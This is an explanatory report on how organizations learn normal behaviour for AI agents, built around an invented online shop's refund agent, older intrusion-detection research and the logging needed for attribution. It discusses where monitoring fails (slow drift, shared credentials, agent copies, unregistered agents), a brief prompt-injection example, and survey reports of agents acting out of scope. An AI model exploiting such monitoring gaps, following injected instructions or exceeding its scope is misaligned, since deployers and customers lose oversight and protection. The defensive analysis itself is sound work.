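# How organizations learn what normal looks like for AI agent behaviour

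## What is a baseline of agent behaviour, and why do organizations want one?

A baseline of agent behaviour is a description, usually statistical, of how an AI agent or a group of agents has acted over a stated period. An organization that knows how many steps its agents usually take, what they usually cost and which systems they usually use can notice when one of those things changes. The idea comes from computer security, where software has for many years learned the habits of employees and their accounts in order to spot stolen passwords and dishonest insiders. Agents are newer, and the market research company Gartner predicts that 40% of enterprise applications will contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from fewer than 5% in 2025. Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam cites that forecast in *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an August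 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, and adds that most organizations have little understanding of what expected behaviour looks like for agents. Exabeam sells behavioural analytics, so Whitelaw has an interest in making this claim, but it would be hard to dispute.

### An agent at work

An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, choosing at least some of the steps itself. An online shop, invented for this example along with its figures, has an agent that answers customers, reads their orders and issues refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, opens the delivery record, checks the refund rules, refunds $34 through the payment system and sends the customer a message. Each of those five actions is a tool call. Together they form a turn, which is the work an agent does between one human input and its next stop. The customer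 then asks whether to send the kettle back. The agent checks the rules again and replies, which makes a second turn of two tool calls. Both turns belong to one session, a continuous run of one agent. The session's trace is the ordered record of all seven calls, with their times, inputs and results.

An ordinary refund program would run the same steps in the same order every time, so its programmer could write down its normal behaviour in advance. The agent's steps depend on what it finds. If the delivery record is missing, it may query the courier, ask the customer for a photograph, or do both. So its normal behaviour has to be learned from the traces by the shop, which is the deployer (the organization that puts the agent to work, as distinct from the provider that makes the model). To do this, the shop must be able to reconstruct which agent did what, and many organizations have trouble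 with that, according to *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026).

A baseline built from such traces has three dimensions. Scope is how far the agent's work extends: its tasks, number of steps, running time and independence from people. Cost is what the work consumes, in money or in tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually bill for a model's use. Access covers the systems, data and permissions that the deployer grants the agent, and those that the agent uses. Each dimension breaks down into things a computer can count. For the shop, a month of 20,000 sessions might give these values:

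| Dimension | Quantity | Typical value | Value that 99 in 100 do not exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tool calls per turn | 4 | 12 |
| Scope | Running time per turn | 20 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Cost | Tokens per session | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost | Money per session | 6 cents | 25 cents |
| Access | Separate systems used per session | 4 | 5 |
| Access | Customer records read per session | 1 | 2 |

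Commercial products track much the same things. Exabeam's *What's New in New-Scale April 2026* (2026) lists request volumes, token usage, tool calls and activity on APIs, the interfaces programs use to communicate with each other.

Against this table, a turn with 40 tool calls is an anomaly, meaning behaviour far enough from the baseline to flag, though it may be harmless. The deployer chooses the threshold. A threshold of 12 tool calls will flag up to one turn in a hundred even in a month when nothing goes wrong, and security staff already have plenty of false alarms. In The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), 94.1% of AI-related alerts of every kind count as noise.

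The table also applies only to this agent, because behaviour has to be judged against what is usual for the particular agent. Whitelaw's example is the time of day. An employee who is active at 3 a.m. may deserve a second look, but an agent may have good reason to run all night. It may also call dozens of services within seconds as part of a single job. A deployer that judged agents by the habits of its staff would flag a lot of ordinary work.

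### Usual, permitted and intended

People who call an agent's action "normal" may mean that it is usual (the agent often does it), permitted (the deployer's rules allow it) or intended (the agent's owner wants it done). In the shop, the agent usually refunds between $20 and $60. Its permission list, the record of what it may open and do, allows refunds of up to $100 and requires a manager's approval for larger ones. The owner intends refunds to go to people whose goods arrived broken or never arrived. The organization can learn what is usual from the traces and what is permitted from the permission list. To learn what is intended, somebody has to ask the owner or read any instructions the owner wrote.

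Leaving intention aside, a session can be usual or unusual, and permitted or not, which gives four combinations. Most sessions, like the one about the cracked kettle, are both usual and permitted. They make up most of any baseline, and nobody needs to look at them.

An action can also be unusual and permitted. Suppose the agent refunds 300 orders in an hour, each for less than $100. Every refund passes the permission check, but the hourly total is far above anything in the traces. A fraudster may have found wording that the agent accepts, or the shop may have recalled a faulty kettle that morning. Nobody can tell which from the count alone. *The Threats That Don't Have Playbooks Yet* (Harrison, 2026), on the blog of the security company Abnormal AI, describes a troubling case in which agents gained write access to dozens of business applications in under a week, with no stolen credentials,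 and no rule flagged it. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) relays a harmless example from a healthcare security leader, this time about a human user, who may open the organization's systems several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. Software that treats the user's return as suspicious will flag someone who is doing their job.

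An agent's usual behaviour can be forbidden if no software enforces the rule against it. Say the shop's payment system never checks for the manager's approval, and the agent has issued about twenty refunds a week of around $150 each since the day it started. The list forbids all of these refunds, but they are part of the baseline, so next week's twenty will look ordinary. To find the problem, someone has to compare the traces with the rule.

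The remaining combination, behaviour that is both unusual and forbidden, is the easiest to catch. For example, a customer's message might contain hidden instructions to send the shop's customer list to an outside address, and the agent might try to follow them. No earlier trace contains such a call and the permission list forbids it, so either check would catch the attempt. A baseline adds least here, because a working permission check would block it regardless.

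Any of the four can be intended or unintended. An agent told to keep customers satisfied might refund anyone who complains twice, including people whose goods arrived intact. If it has done so since launch and the sums stay under $100, the behaviour is both usual and permitted. The owner never wanted it, but neither the baseline nor the permission list will reveal it. Agents seem to depart from their owners' intentions often. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that share from a survey by the research firm EMA about actions beyond an agent's intended scope. The figure doesn't show how many of those actions were unusual for the agent or forbidden to it, so we can't tell how many either check could have caught.

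A baseline can only show whether behaviour is usual, because a deployer computes it from past actions alone, without considering any rule or purpose. If an agent has misbehaved steadily since its first day, its baseline will consist of that misbehaviour.

A permission list can block an action before it happens, whereas an alarm from a baseline often comes afterwards. But the list nearly always allows much more than the agent actually does. Because the agent chooses its own steps, the deployer must grant whatever it might need, including things it will need twice a year. Many agents have even wider permissions. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents people build inside customer-record systems and project trackers often run on an employee's credentials. Such an agent may do whatever the employee may do, so its permissions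 are a poor guide to what it is for.

A simple permission list also checks each action separately, so an agent that may read one order may read ten thousand. Whitelaw likewise points out that a sequence of individually legitimate actions can have a harmful result. Exabeam's *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise* proposes a different test, whether the behaviour makes sense "for that agent in that workflow at that time".

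Tighter permission rules are worth having, but an organization needs a baseline to set them well. A cap of 40 refunds an hour would prevent the shop's agent from issuing a burst of 300. To choose 40 rather than 10 or 400, though, the shop has to know how many refunds the agent issues in a busy hour. Many well-chosen limits were probably set this way, by turning a baseline into a rule.

### What organizations use baselines for

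Security is the use of baselines that gets the most attention. An attacker who takes over an agent, or steals its credentials, has valid permissions, and Whitelaw argues for behavioural analytics because behaviour often reveals a compromise that credentials do not. If a session of the shop's agent reads 5,000 customer records where one is typical, the count will look abnormal even though the login looks fine. Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, calls baselining one of the most important steps a company can take to keep agents from going rogue or being used by attackers for sabotage or data theft. Geller reports that, according to experts, companies cannot refine their detection tools without a clear picture of how agents normally operate on their networks.

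The same counts are also useful to the people who pay for the agent. Suppose an employee pastes the whole product catalogue into the agent's standing instructions, and a typical session goes from 15,000 tokens to 90,000. The refunds are still correct and no customer complains, so the rise in tokens is the only sign of a problem. Without a baseline, the shop may not notice it until the invoice arrives.

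Faults show up in a similar way. When the courier changes the format of its delivery records, the agent may retry each lookup several times, doubling its tool calls per turn without any attack. With faults, a drop can be as informative as a rise. If the shop issues 300 refunds on most days and none on Tuesday, the most likely explanation is a broken connection to the payment system, and a team that watched only for increases would miss it.

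Baselines can also help an organization decide how much independence to grant an agent. Before the shop's owner lets the agent issue refunds of up to $250 alone, the owner would benefit from knowing how often it proposes such refunds and how often managers turn them down. Many organizations seem to have granted independence before gathering this kind of information. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% let agents act without human sign-off, while 49% can audit every agent action. If both shares describe the same group, at least 21% of organizations let agents act unapproved and cannot audit everything they do. Even a good record from months of supervised work may not predict how the agent will behave alone, because it may receive different requests, or handle them differently, once the managers step back.

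### How many organizations keep baselines

In a survey published on 5 November 2026 as its *2026 State of Behavioral Security Report*, Abnormal AI asked security professionals where their organizations would invest most in behavioural monitoring over the next two years. According to Pogorelec's account of the results, 43% named AI agents, more than three times the share that named API integrations, the next most common answer.

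The respondents split sharply over how well their organizations establish and maintain baselines for agents. Nearly half (46%, according to Geller) answered "not at all effective", and about two in five chose very or extremely effective. That leaves roughly one in seven in between, though one would expect many people to place themselves in the middle on a question about skill. Perhaps organizations with a few simple agents find the job easy and those with many find it hopeless. Or perhaps respondents understood "baseline" differently, since "normal" can mean many things. Geller writes that these professionals are "unable to establish safe baselines", which is a stronger claim than their low ratings of their own organizations support.

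There are reasons to be cautious about all these numbers. Abnormal AI sells the kind of tools the survey asks about and has announced that it is extending its behavioural products to AI risks, including a new product for the visibility and control of AI. It therefore benefits from a finding that customers need such tools and plan to buy them. A search found neither the survey's sample size nor how Abnormal AI recruited its respondents, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for any of the shares. The answers are also opinions, and a security team that believes its baselines work may never have tested them.

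In the survey, 76.2% of respondents said their organizations maintain baselines for user sign-ins and authentication, but only about half said so for AI agents. Coverage was also about half for API integrations and for service accounts, which ordinary programs use to run scheduled jobs such as backups, even though both are much older than AI agents and far more predictable. On these figures, organizations are about as likely to have baselines for agents as for other software, and much more likely to have them for people. Yet about 72% of respondents said their organizations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from human ones.

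## How did security teams learn what was normal before AI agents?

For decades, security teams have worked out what is normal for people and programs. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning gave the field its general plan in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesized that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system has to use the system abnormally, so a record of normal use should help expose break-ins, even kinds nobody has seen before.

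### Denning's profiles

In Denning's model, subjects (usually a computer's users) act on objects such as files, programs and printers. Each action leaves an audit record of the subject, the action, the object, any error, the resources used and the time. Software turns these records into profiles, such as one for how often an employee logs in and another for how much processor time the employee's programs use. Every profile tracks a count of events, the time between two events, or the amount of some resource used. An AI agent's baseline tracks the same kinds of quantities, including tool calls, running times and tokens.

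The model offers several tests for whether a new value fits a profile. The simplest is a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of wrong passwords within a few minutes. A more flexible test flags any value more than *d* standard deviations from the mean of past values. The standard deviation measures how widely those values spread. Suppose an employee opens 50 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If *d* is 4, the software flags any day with fewer than 18 files or more than 82. Nobody has to decide in advance how many files is a lot, and the limits can differ for each employee.

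How often this test raises false alarms depends on how the data are distributed. Denning cites Chebyshev's inequality, a theorem that at most 1/*d*² of values lie that far out, whatever their distribution. For *d* = 4 that limit is one in 16, but if the daily counts follow a bell curve, the true figure is about one in 16,000. Computer activity often includes a few enormous values, so a team that assumes a bell curve will probably get more alarms than it planned for.

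Denning's other tests use several quantities together, the timing of events, or how often one type of event follows another. SRI, the research institute where Denning developed the model, later built NIDES, which learned what was normal for individual users, groups, remote computers and the monitored system as a whole. NIDES gave older records less and less weight. For nearly all its measures, the weight fell according to how many new records had arrived, rather than how many days had passed.

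### Learning a program's habits from short sequences

People's normal behaviour shifts as they change jobs, go on holiday and pick up new habits. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) avoided this problem by watching programs instead. They chose programs that run with full administrator privileges, such as sendmail, which delivers email. These programs do a limited job in much the same way every day, and attackers often try to take them over. To open a file or use the network, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the operating system. The team recorded only the order of these calls, not details such as which file each call concerned.

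The 1996 version stored pairs of calls and the distance between them. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, switched to storing whole sequences, which is easier to follow. In their example, a program makes seven calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap. (The call mmap makes a file available in memory.) A window three calls wide slides along this list one call at a time and takes in five sequences. The fifth is the same as the first, so the database of normal behaviour holds four:

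- open, read, mmap
- read, mmap, mmap
- mmap, mmap, open
- mmap, open, read

Now the program runs again, and its sixth call is mmap instead of read. The same window gives:

| Sequence in the new run | In the database? |
|---|---|
| open, read, mmap | Yes |
| read, mmap, mmap | Yes |
| mmap, mmap, open | Yes |
| mmap, open, mmap | No |
| open, mmap, mmap | No |

Two of the five sequences are mismatches, a rate of 40%. Hofmeyr and colleagues also counted the positions at which each mismatch differs from the closest stored sequence. Both mismatches here differ at one position. A security team can use that count to ignore sequences that nearly match a stored one and raise an alarm only for those unlike anything in the database.

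The method depends on programs being repetitive, and sendmail was more repetitive than Forrest and colleagues expected. They sent it 112 specially written messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls, and almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. In the 1998 version, which used windows of ten calls, the database held only 1,318 sequences, although the 53 kinds of call in it could form about 10¹⁷. With a window of six, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the patterns produced by known attacks on sendmail and a printing program were missing from the database. Normal mail was certain to produce no mismatches, because the team had built the database by adding every pattern that normal mail produced.

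Hofmeyr and colleagues tested false alarms more fairly by tracing the printing program in daily use on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for two weeks. After learning from 700 print jobs, the method raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Learning from 1,400 jobs halved that rate. Some of these alarms pointed to real faults, such as a disk with no room for the log file. The researchers had only one attack to test on this program, so they could learn little about how many attacks the method would miss.

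They also traced the same program at the University of New Mexico. Only 141 sequences appeared in both databases, which was 40% of New Mexico's and 29% of MIT's. So each site had its own version of normal, even with identical software. But the attack looked almost the same at both, with 16 unfamiliar sequences in common.

### From system calls to tool calls

A deployer can treat an agent's tool calls the same way. In the turn about the cracked kettle, the shop's agent looked up the order, opened the delivery record, checked the refund rules, issued the refund and sent a message. A window of three gives three sequences to store. If a later turn has the same calls except for opening the delivery record, it has two sequences. "Rules, refund, message" is in the database but "order, rules, refund" is new, so half of the turn is a mismatch. A simple count would miss the skipped check, because the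 turn has four tool calls, which is the typical number.

Exabeam, a security vendor, recommends something similar for agents. Its example, which is an illustration rather than a test result, is a coding assistant that normally summarizes source code. One day the assistant opens new repositories, calls unfamiliar APIs and starts sending messages outside the company. Each step may be harmless, but together they look worrying.

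The old method would need changes to work for AI agents. Because it ignores the details of each call, a refund of $34 looks the same as one of $3,400. It also records only whether a sequence has occurred, so a burst of 300 ordinary refunds would produce no mismatches. For a coding agent, a single "run a command" tool might cover both listing files and deleting them. The deployer could split each tool's calls into several types, such as refunds above and below $100, but more types mean more possible sequences and a longer wait before the database is complete.

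Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work because most programs' code does not change and makes its system calls at fixed places. An agent does not make its calls at fixed places, so when it queries the courier about a missing delivery record, the sequences it produces may be new but entirely sensible. Whether this ruins the method depends on the agent, and a deployer can find out by plotting the number of new sequences against the number of sessions. For sendmail, the curve soon went flat. If an agent's curve keeps climbing after thousands of sessions, unfamiliar sequences are part of its normal behaviour and don't reliably signal a problem.

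### Comparing people with themselves and their colleagues

Hofmeyr and colleagues acknowledged that their method would miss an intruder who logs in with somebody else's password, because every program would then run as usual. User and entity behaviour analytics is security software meant for this case. It learns the usual activity of each person, account or device and scores departures from it. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes how this works in Sentinel, the company's security monitoring product.

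Suppose an accountant signs in from Portugal and opens the payroll database. Security software first checks the accountant's own history. According to Microsoft's reference tables, it looks back 90 days to judge whether this is the accountant's first sign-in from Portugal, 180 days to judge whether they have opened this database before, and 10 days to judge whether an action is uncommon for them.

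Another baseline is the pooled behaviour of a user's peers, meaning people with similar jobs. Sentinel ranks up to 20 peers for each user, based on information such as shared security groups and mailing lists. Small groups count for more because two people on a payroll list of six probably have more similar jobs than two people on the all-staff list. If the other accountants open the payroll database every week, the accountant's first visit looks much less strange. The software also checks how common the action is across the whole organization.

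Each activity then gets a score from 0 to 10, which Microsoft describes in terms of how likely this user is to perform it. A score of 10 therefore means that the activity is very unusual for the accountant, but not that it is probably an attack.

One odd sign-in rarely justifies an investigation, so Microsoft's software combines the scores of separate events into one priority score per user. The security company Splunk has an equivalent called the entity risk score. Several weak signals, such as a new country, a new database and a large download, can together move someone up the list of users to investigate. Someone who is simply very active could also move up, unless the product corrects for volume. That would be a nuisance with agents, since some are active all day and night.

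Finally, an analyst reviews the people with the highest scores. In Sentinel, the accountant's page shows the three biggest anomalies of the past 30 days and links to more detail. The analyst may check the original logs or ring the accountant, who might explain that they are on holiday in Lisbon and worried about a payroll deadline. Splunk's customers can then suppress behaviour they know is safe, so that it stops raising the score.

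### How accurate is it?

Independent public measurements of the commercial products are hard to find. Most of the published evidence concerns research systems, and much of it relies on one synthetic dataset, the CERT Insider Threat Dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes a widely used version that simulates 1,000 employees over 17 months. Seventy of them, or 7%, are malicious, which is a larger share than most real companies would expect. Malicious actions are much rarer. *MambaITD* (2025) counts 7,323 anomalies among 32.8 million events, or about one in 4,500.

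The simulated honest employees in the CERT data are a bigger problem than the simulated criminals. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google staff, points out that the ordinary activity was generated by random sampling. Real employees are more varied and less predictable, so a detector that raises few false alarms on the CERT data may raise many more in a real company. *Chimera* (2025) also blames unrealistic data for high false-alarm rates and for detectors that work poorly when moved to a new organization. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the CERT data contain no Slack threads or pull requests, and that researchers can't use them to generate new labelled examples for an organization of a different size. *Chimera* and *OrgForge-IT* both propose ways to generate better synthetic data, which gives them a reason to emphasize the old set's faults, but *Facade*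 offers no replacement and is just as critical.

*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports a more realistic test, which used 16 months of recorded activity from 5,500 real computer users. A separate red team (people who play the attacker) added 54 insider attacks to the data, based on 28 scenarios, without telling the developers what to look for. PRODIGAL combined dozens of detectors, some of which compared users with their own past and some with their peers. The combined ranking performed within 5% of the best single detector, which the team could identify only afterwards. This is useful because a security team never knows in advance which detector will suit the next attack.

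Their main measure was the probability that a random malicious day ranks above a random innocent one. Goldberg and colleagues warn that this measure may be less suitable when malicious days are very rare. For example, if 5,500 people work 20 days a month, a detector that scores 95% still ranks about 5,500 innocent days each month above the average malicious one. The team also could not say how many of its alarms about real users were false, because nobody knew which of those users, if any, were malicious.

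### Why successful research seldom reached daily use

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for network traffic, but few organizations relied on them, even though machine learning was working well for product recommendations and spam filtering. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that this was partly because machine learning is better at recognizing things that resemble its examples than at finding things unlike anything it has seen, which is what an anomaly detector needs to do.

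They also argued that mistakes do more harm in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be a disaster. Network traffic varies enormously even when nothing is wrong, which makes false alarms common. When an alarm sounds, the operator learns that something is unusual but not what it means, a difficulty Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. Researchers also had too little realistic data to train or test detectors. Sommer and Paxson did not consider anomaly detection hopeless, and they advised researchers to pick a narrow, well-understood threat and to study why a detector succeeds or fails as well as how often.

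Facade, which Google has used against insider threats since 2018, is probably the best solution so far to the problem of false alarms. Kantchelian and colleagues report a false-positive rate as low as 0.0003% for single events, such as one improper look at a sensitive document. Earlier studies often reported rates around 1%, and even 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alerts a day at a company with ten million daily events. The team wanted a system that required no more than ten investigations a day.

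Facade relies largely on context. One neural network takes in facts about the employee, such as role, team, projects and meetings. Another takes in facts about the resource, mainly who has opened it before. Each network turns its facts into a list of numbers, and the anomaly score is the distance between the two lists. An engineer who opens another team's design document gets a low score if the two teams are partners and a high score if the engineer has no connection to that team. Google trained Facade on ordinary activity, which it assumed was nearly all harmless, and on artificial anomalies made by mismatching employees and resources, so it did not need examples of past attacks.

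This also partly closes the semantic gap, because an analyst can investigate a finding such as "nobody on this person's team has ever worked with the people who use this file". Testing is still difficult. Google tested Facade on private data, using simulated attacks, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, and the researchers accept that a very low false-alarm rate means missing more attacks. Facade also covers only human identities, so we can't tell from its results how well the same approach would work for agents.

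### What these methods assume, and whether agents fit

All of these methods need somebody or something to attach a history to. An employee's account may last for years, and a deployer can give an agent an equally lasting account, but many have not. When an agent runs on an employee's credentials, its actions go into the employee's profile and spoil the baseline for both. Even an agent with its own account may run as hundreds of simultaneous copies, or keep its name while the deployer replaces the model underneath. The copies are a particular problem for one of Facade's filters, which reduces false alarms by discarding an anomaly when several people with similar colleagues do much the same thing at about the same time, on the theory that they share a business reason and that an attacker would struggle to compromise them all. A single bad instruction could affect every copy of an agent at once,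 and the filter would then discard the evidence.

Baselines also need behaviour that repeats. An agent with a narrow job may repeat itself more than any employee would. The shop's agent, for example, handles the same few kinds of complaint thousands of times a month. A baseline suits a general-purpose assistant much less well, because the assistant may book travel for one person and then analyse a spreadsheet for another, and it can take different steps for the same request on different days.

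Busy agents produce plenty of history. Microsoft says its customizable anomaly detectors typically train for 7 to 21 days, and the shop's agent would get through thousands of sessions in that time. But 5,000 sessions from one week in March don't include the Christmas rush, so a large number of records can't fully replace a long period. Other agents have little history because a deployer may create an agent for one job and delete it the same afternoon. Sentinel labels any account less than 30 days old as new, so such an agent would carry that label until it was deleted. Its deployer would have to rely on a peer group, or on context, as Google does. Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade can score users and resources that were absent from its training data. That may help with new agents, but a new employee arrives with a team and a calendar of meetings, and a new agent may have neither.

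Agents most clearly break the assumption that normal behaviour changes slowly. Older systems adjusted each user's profile a little at a time and treated sudden changes as suspicious. An agent's behaviour can change overnight because its deployer installed a new model, edited its instructions or gave it another tool. Between such changes, the agent may behave more consistently than a person. The deployer also knows the date of any change it made itself, so it can expect alarms that day and start relearning what is normal. Slow change is also a risk, for agents as well as people, because a baseline that adapts to legitimate drift (change over time in usual behaviour) will also adapt to malicious drift. A fraudster who increases the shop's weekly refunds by 2% each week will double them in about eight months without causing a sudden jump.

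## What must be recorded before an agent's behaviour can be compared?

To compare an agent with its past behaviour, a deployer has to know which past actions the agent took. Companies already log a great deal, but each system logs only its own part of a job, and the parts are hard to join afterwards.

### One question, five log entries

Suppose the manager of the shop's returns department asks a planning agent which buyers of the recalled kettle are still waiting for a refund. The planning agent splits the job and gives part of it to a second agent, which looks up customers through a tool. The tool runs on a server that has its own service account on the customer database, svc-orders. The job leaves entries in five logs:

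| Log | What the entry contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat application | The manager's name and question, 14:02:05 | Everything that happened next |
| Model provider | The shop's API key, the model, 9,200 tokens | The manager |
| Second agent | A request to find buyers of the kettle | The planning agent and its session |
| Tool server | A call to "find customers" and its inputs | The agent that made the call |
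| Customer database | svc-orders read 1,140 rows, 14:02:31 | Everyone except svc-orders |

The manager's identity is the first to be lost from the record, because the planning agent calls the model with the shop's API key. This key is a secret code that identifies the paying customer, and all the shop's agents share it. The planning agent's identity is lost at the handover, because the second agent starts its own session. The second agent's identity is lost when the tool server opens the database under the svc-orders account.

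*Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from the security vendor Exabeam, describes how logs can lose the connection between a user and an agent's actions. Logs show whichever credential the agent used at each step, and one workflow may use an API key for one system and a service account for the next. Whether the user is identified in the first place depends on the product. ChatGPT's conversation logs for companies include the user's email address, while those of Google's Gemini Enterprise don't consistently identify the user by default.

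An analyst might be able to match the entries by time at a quiet hour. But if 40 sessions use svc-orders in the same minute, an entry matched only by time could belong to any of them.

Baselines are also less reliable when records don't link each action to the agent that took it. Suppose three agents share the account svc-orders and together make 9,000 reads a day, with the least active making 500 of them. If that agent doubles its reads, the account's total rises by less than 6%, which is probably too small to cross most thresholds.

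### The fields that restore the links

Eight fields would let the shop put the job back together:

| Field | Value for the kettle question | What the shop can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting user | The returns manager | One person's requests with a colleague's |
| Agent | Customer lookup agent, version 3 | The agent with its own past |
| Model version | The exact model that answered | Behaviour before and after a model change |
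| Session | One identifier for the session, plus that of the session that started it | Whole jobs as well as single calls |
| Tool | "Find customers" | The mix and order of tools |
| Permission used | Read access to customer records, through svc-orders | Access granted with access used |
| Result | Success, 1,140 rows | Failure rates and amounts of data |
| Cost | 9,200 tokens, about 4 cents | Spending per job |

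The permission matters because the second agent might have used the manager's own login instead of svc-orders. The rows would be the same, but the agent could have done anything the manager is allowed to do. The shop should also record the model version used as well as the name it requested, since a general model name can point to different versions over time.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) publishes a longer list for teams just starting out. It adds the version of the agent's instructions, the number of retries, whether a call had side effects and whether someone approved it.

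Most of these fields are useful only if a common identifier connects the entries. In tracing, each operation produces a span, a record of its start time, its end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the operation that caused it. The software also attaches one shared identifier to every request it sends, and the receiving system copies that identifier into its own records. The spans then form a tree, with the manager's question at the top and the database read at the bottom.

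This works only as far as each system passes the identifier on. AAIF reports that a specification dated 28 July 2026 settled how to do so in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. An identifier can now follow a call through the tool server to whatever that server calls next. Anthropic says its coding agent, Claude Code, can also pass an identifier to every command it runs. But its interactive sessions ignore incoming identifiers, so a session that a person starts at the keyboard always begins a new tree. The customer database may also have nowhere to put an identifier unless the tool server writes it into the query as a comment.

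### A shared vocabulary that is still changing

OpenTelemetry, an open standard with free software for recording what programs do, has generative AI conventions that give these fields common names. The conventions are unfinished, so the names can change. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for a stable version. The conventions moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported on 4 December that everything in them was still labelled "Development".

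OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model, token counts and any error. None of the fields it requires or recommends for a call to an agent records the person who made the request or the permission the agent used. A deployer can add fields for these, but two departments of the same company may well name them differently.

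Renaming a recorded field can make an agent's behaviour appear to change. Version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". If a company counts model calls by the old field, an agent's activity will seem to stop when the company updates its software. OpenTelemetry tells existing tools to keep their older names by default, which prevents some of these errors but leaves many companies with both old and new names in their records.

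Fields with the same name can also hold different quantities. Suppose an agent sends 50,000 tokens, and the provider already has 45,000 of them in a cache, a temporary store that makes repeated text cheaper. Holloran explains that OpenAI includes cached tokens in its count of input tokens, while Anthropic leaves them out, so OpenAI would report 50,000 and Anthropic 5,000. OpenTelemetry's field should include cached tokens, so the deployer has to convert Anthropic's figure before comparing them.

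Support for the conventions is growing but patchy. Since October 2026, customers have been able to export traces of agent turns, model calls and tool use that follow the conventions, according to Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026). Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar export for whole sessions of Salesforce's agents. Both are beta releases. For other agents, somebody has to write code that produces the spans. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that doing this for each new framework (a software kit for building agents) takes substantial engineering time, and the project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers on the hosting company Cloudflare's platform who call models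 without a supported framework must supply the identity fields on each call themselves. If they forget to do so on a call, the resulting action can't be attributed to anyone.

### Identities and registries

A trace identifier is also easy to fake. Any program that can reach the tool server can attach any identifier, and the server will usually copy it without checking. Credentials are safer evidence because the receiving system verifies them before it acts, so it helps if each agent has its own.

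Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent under Microsoft's management system an identity in the customer's directory, with owners, sign-in logs and risk scoring (Scalzi, 2026, *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*). Google announced in April 2026 that its customers can assign each agent a unique cryptographic ID for use in every action (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*).

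With such an identity, the shop's database could log the customer lookup agent instead of svc-orders. But the tool server would have to pass the agent's identity along, and many tool servers probably use their own account instead. The shop would also need traces to see who made the request and which session it came from.

Google's announcement also included an agent registry, a list of a company's agents, tools and skills. A company can check its logs against this list. If a registered agent has sent no traces for a week, it is either idle or no longer being recorded properly. If an agent appears in the logs but not in the registry, somebody has deployed it without telling the security team.

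Exabeam considers it most effective to enrol agents as formal users, like employees. Exabeam would benefit from this because its existing software could then monitor agents without modification, but the argument is sound for an agent with a lasting job. Exabeam accepts that enrolment isn't practical for many agents that use several credentials.

### Agents that escape the records

Each monitoring product covers only certain agents. Scalzi reports that Microsoft Defender covers agents built with Microsoft's own tools, outside agents whose developers used Microsoft's software kit, and some agents on employees' computers. Full monitoring of those local agents supports four products: Claude Code, Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. Defender can inspect the network requests of other local agents, but this feature was still in testing in November 2026. Google's anomaly detector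 is narrower. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* limits it to agents that are built with Google's Python kit and run on Google's runtime, and warns that others "aren't discoverable".

An employee can also start an agent on a laptop with a personal API key and never register it. The security team may see only odd activity on the employee's account. Some companies route all requests to AI models through one server, called a gateway, which records the model, the tokens and the timing. But Wang points out that a gateway misses planning and tools that run locally, as well as any call that bypasses it. Calls made with an employee's personal key are likely to bypass it. Wang's account of these gaps is more credible because it appears on the site of TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway.

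A company that scans its systems for agents once an hour will miss most of those that exist for only seconds. An agent that exists for 20 seconds has a one in 180 chance of being present during a scan. The software that creates these agents therefore has to record them when they start.

Even then, giving every copy a new identifier produces a poor baseline. If the shop creates 500 short-lived lookup agents a day and treats each as a separate agent, it gets 500 histories of one session each. Recording which template each copy came from lets it combine those sessions into a single history that grows by 500 sessions a day. AAIF recommends linking each sub-agent's trace to its parent's, which would also let the shop group sessions by the agent that created the copies.

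### What the model provider sees

A model provider has far more data than any deployer, but it may not know which requests belong together. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports "no reliable way" to link separate requests to the company's public API into agent sessions, so the researchers analysed a sample of 998,481 tool calls individually. They could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, which is Anthropic's own product.

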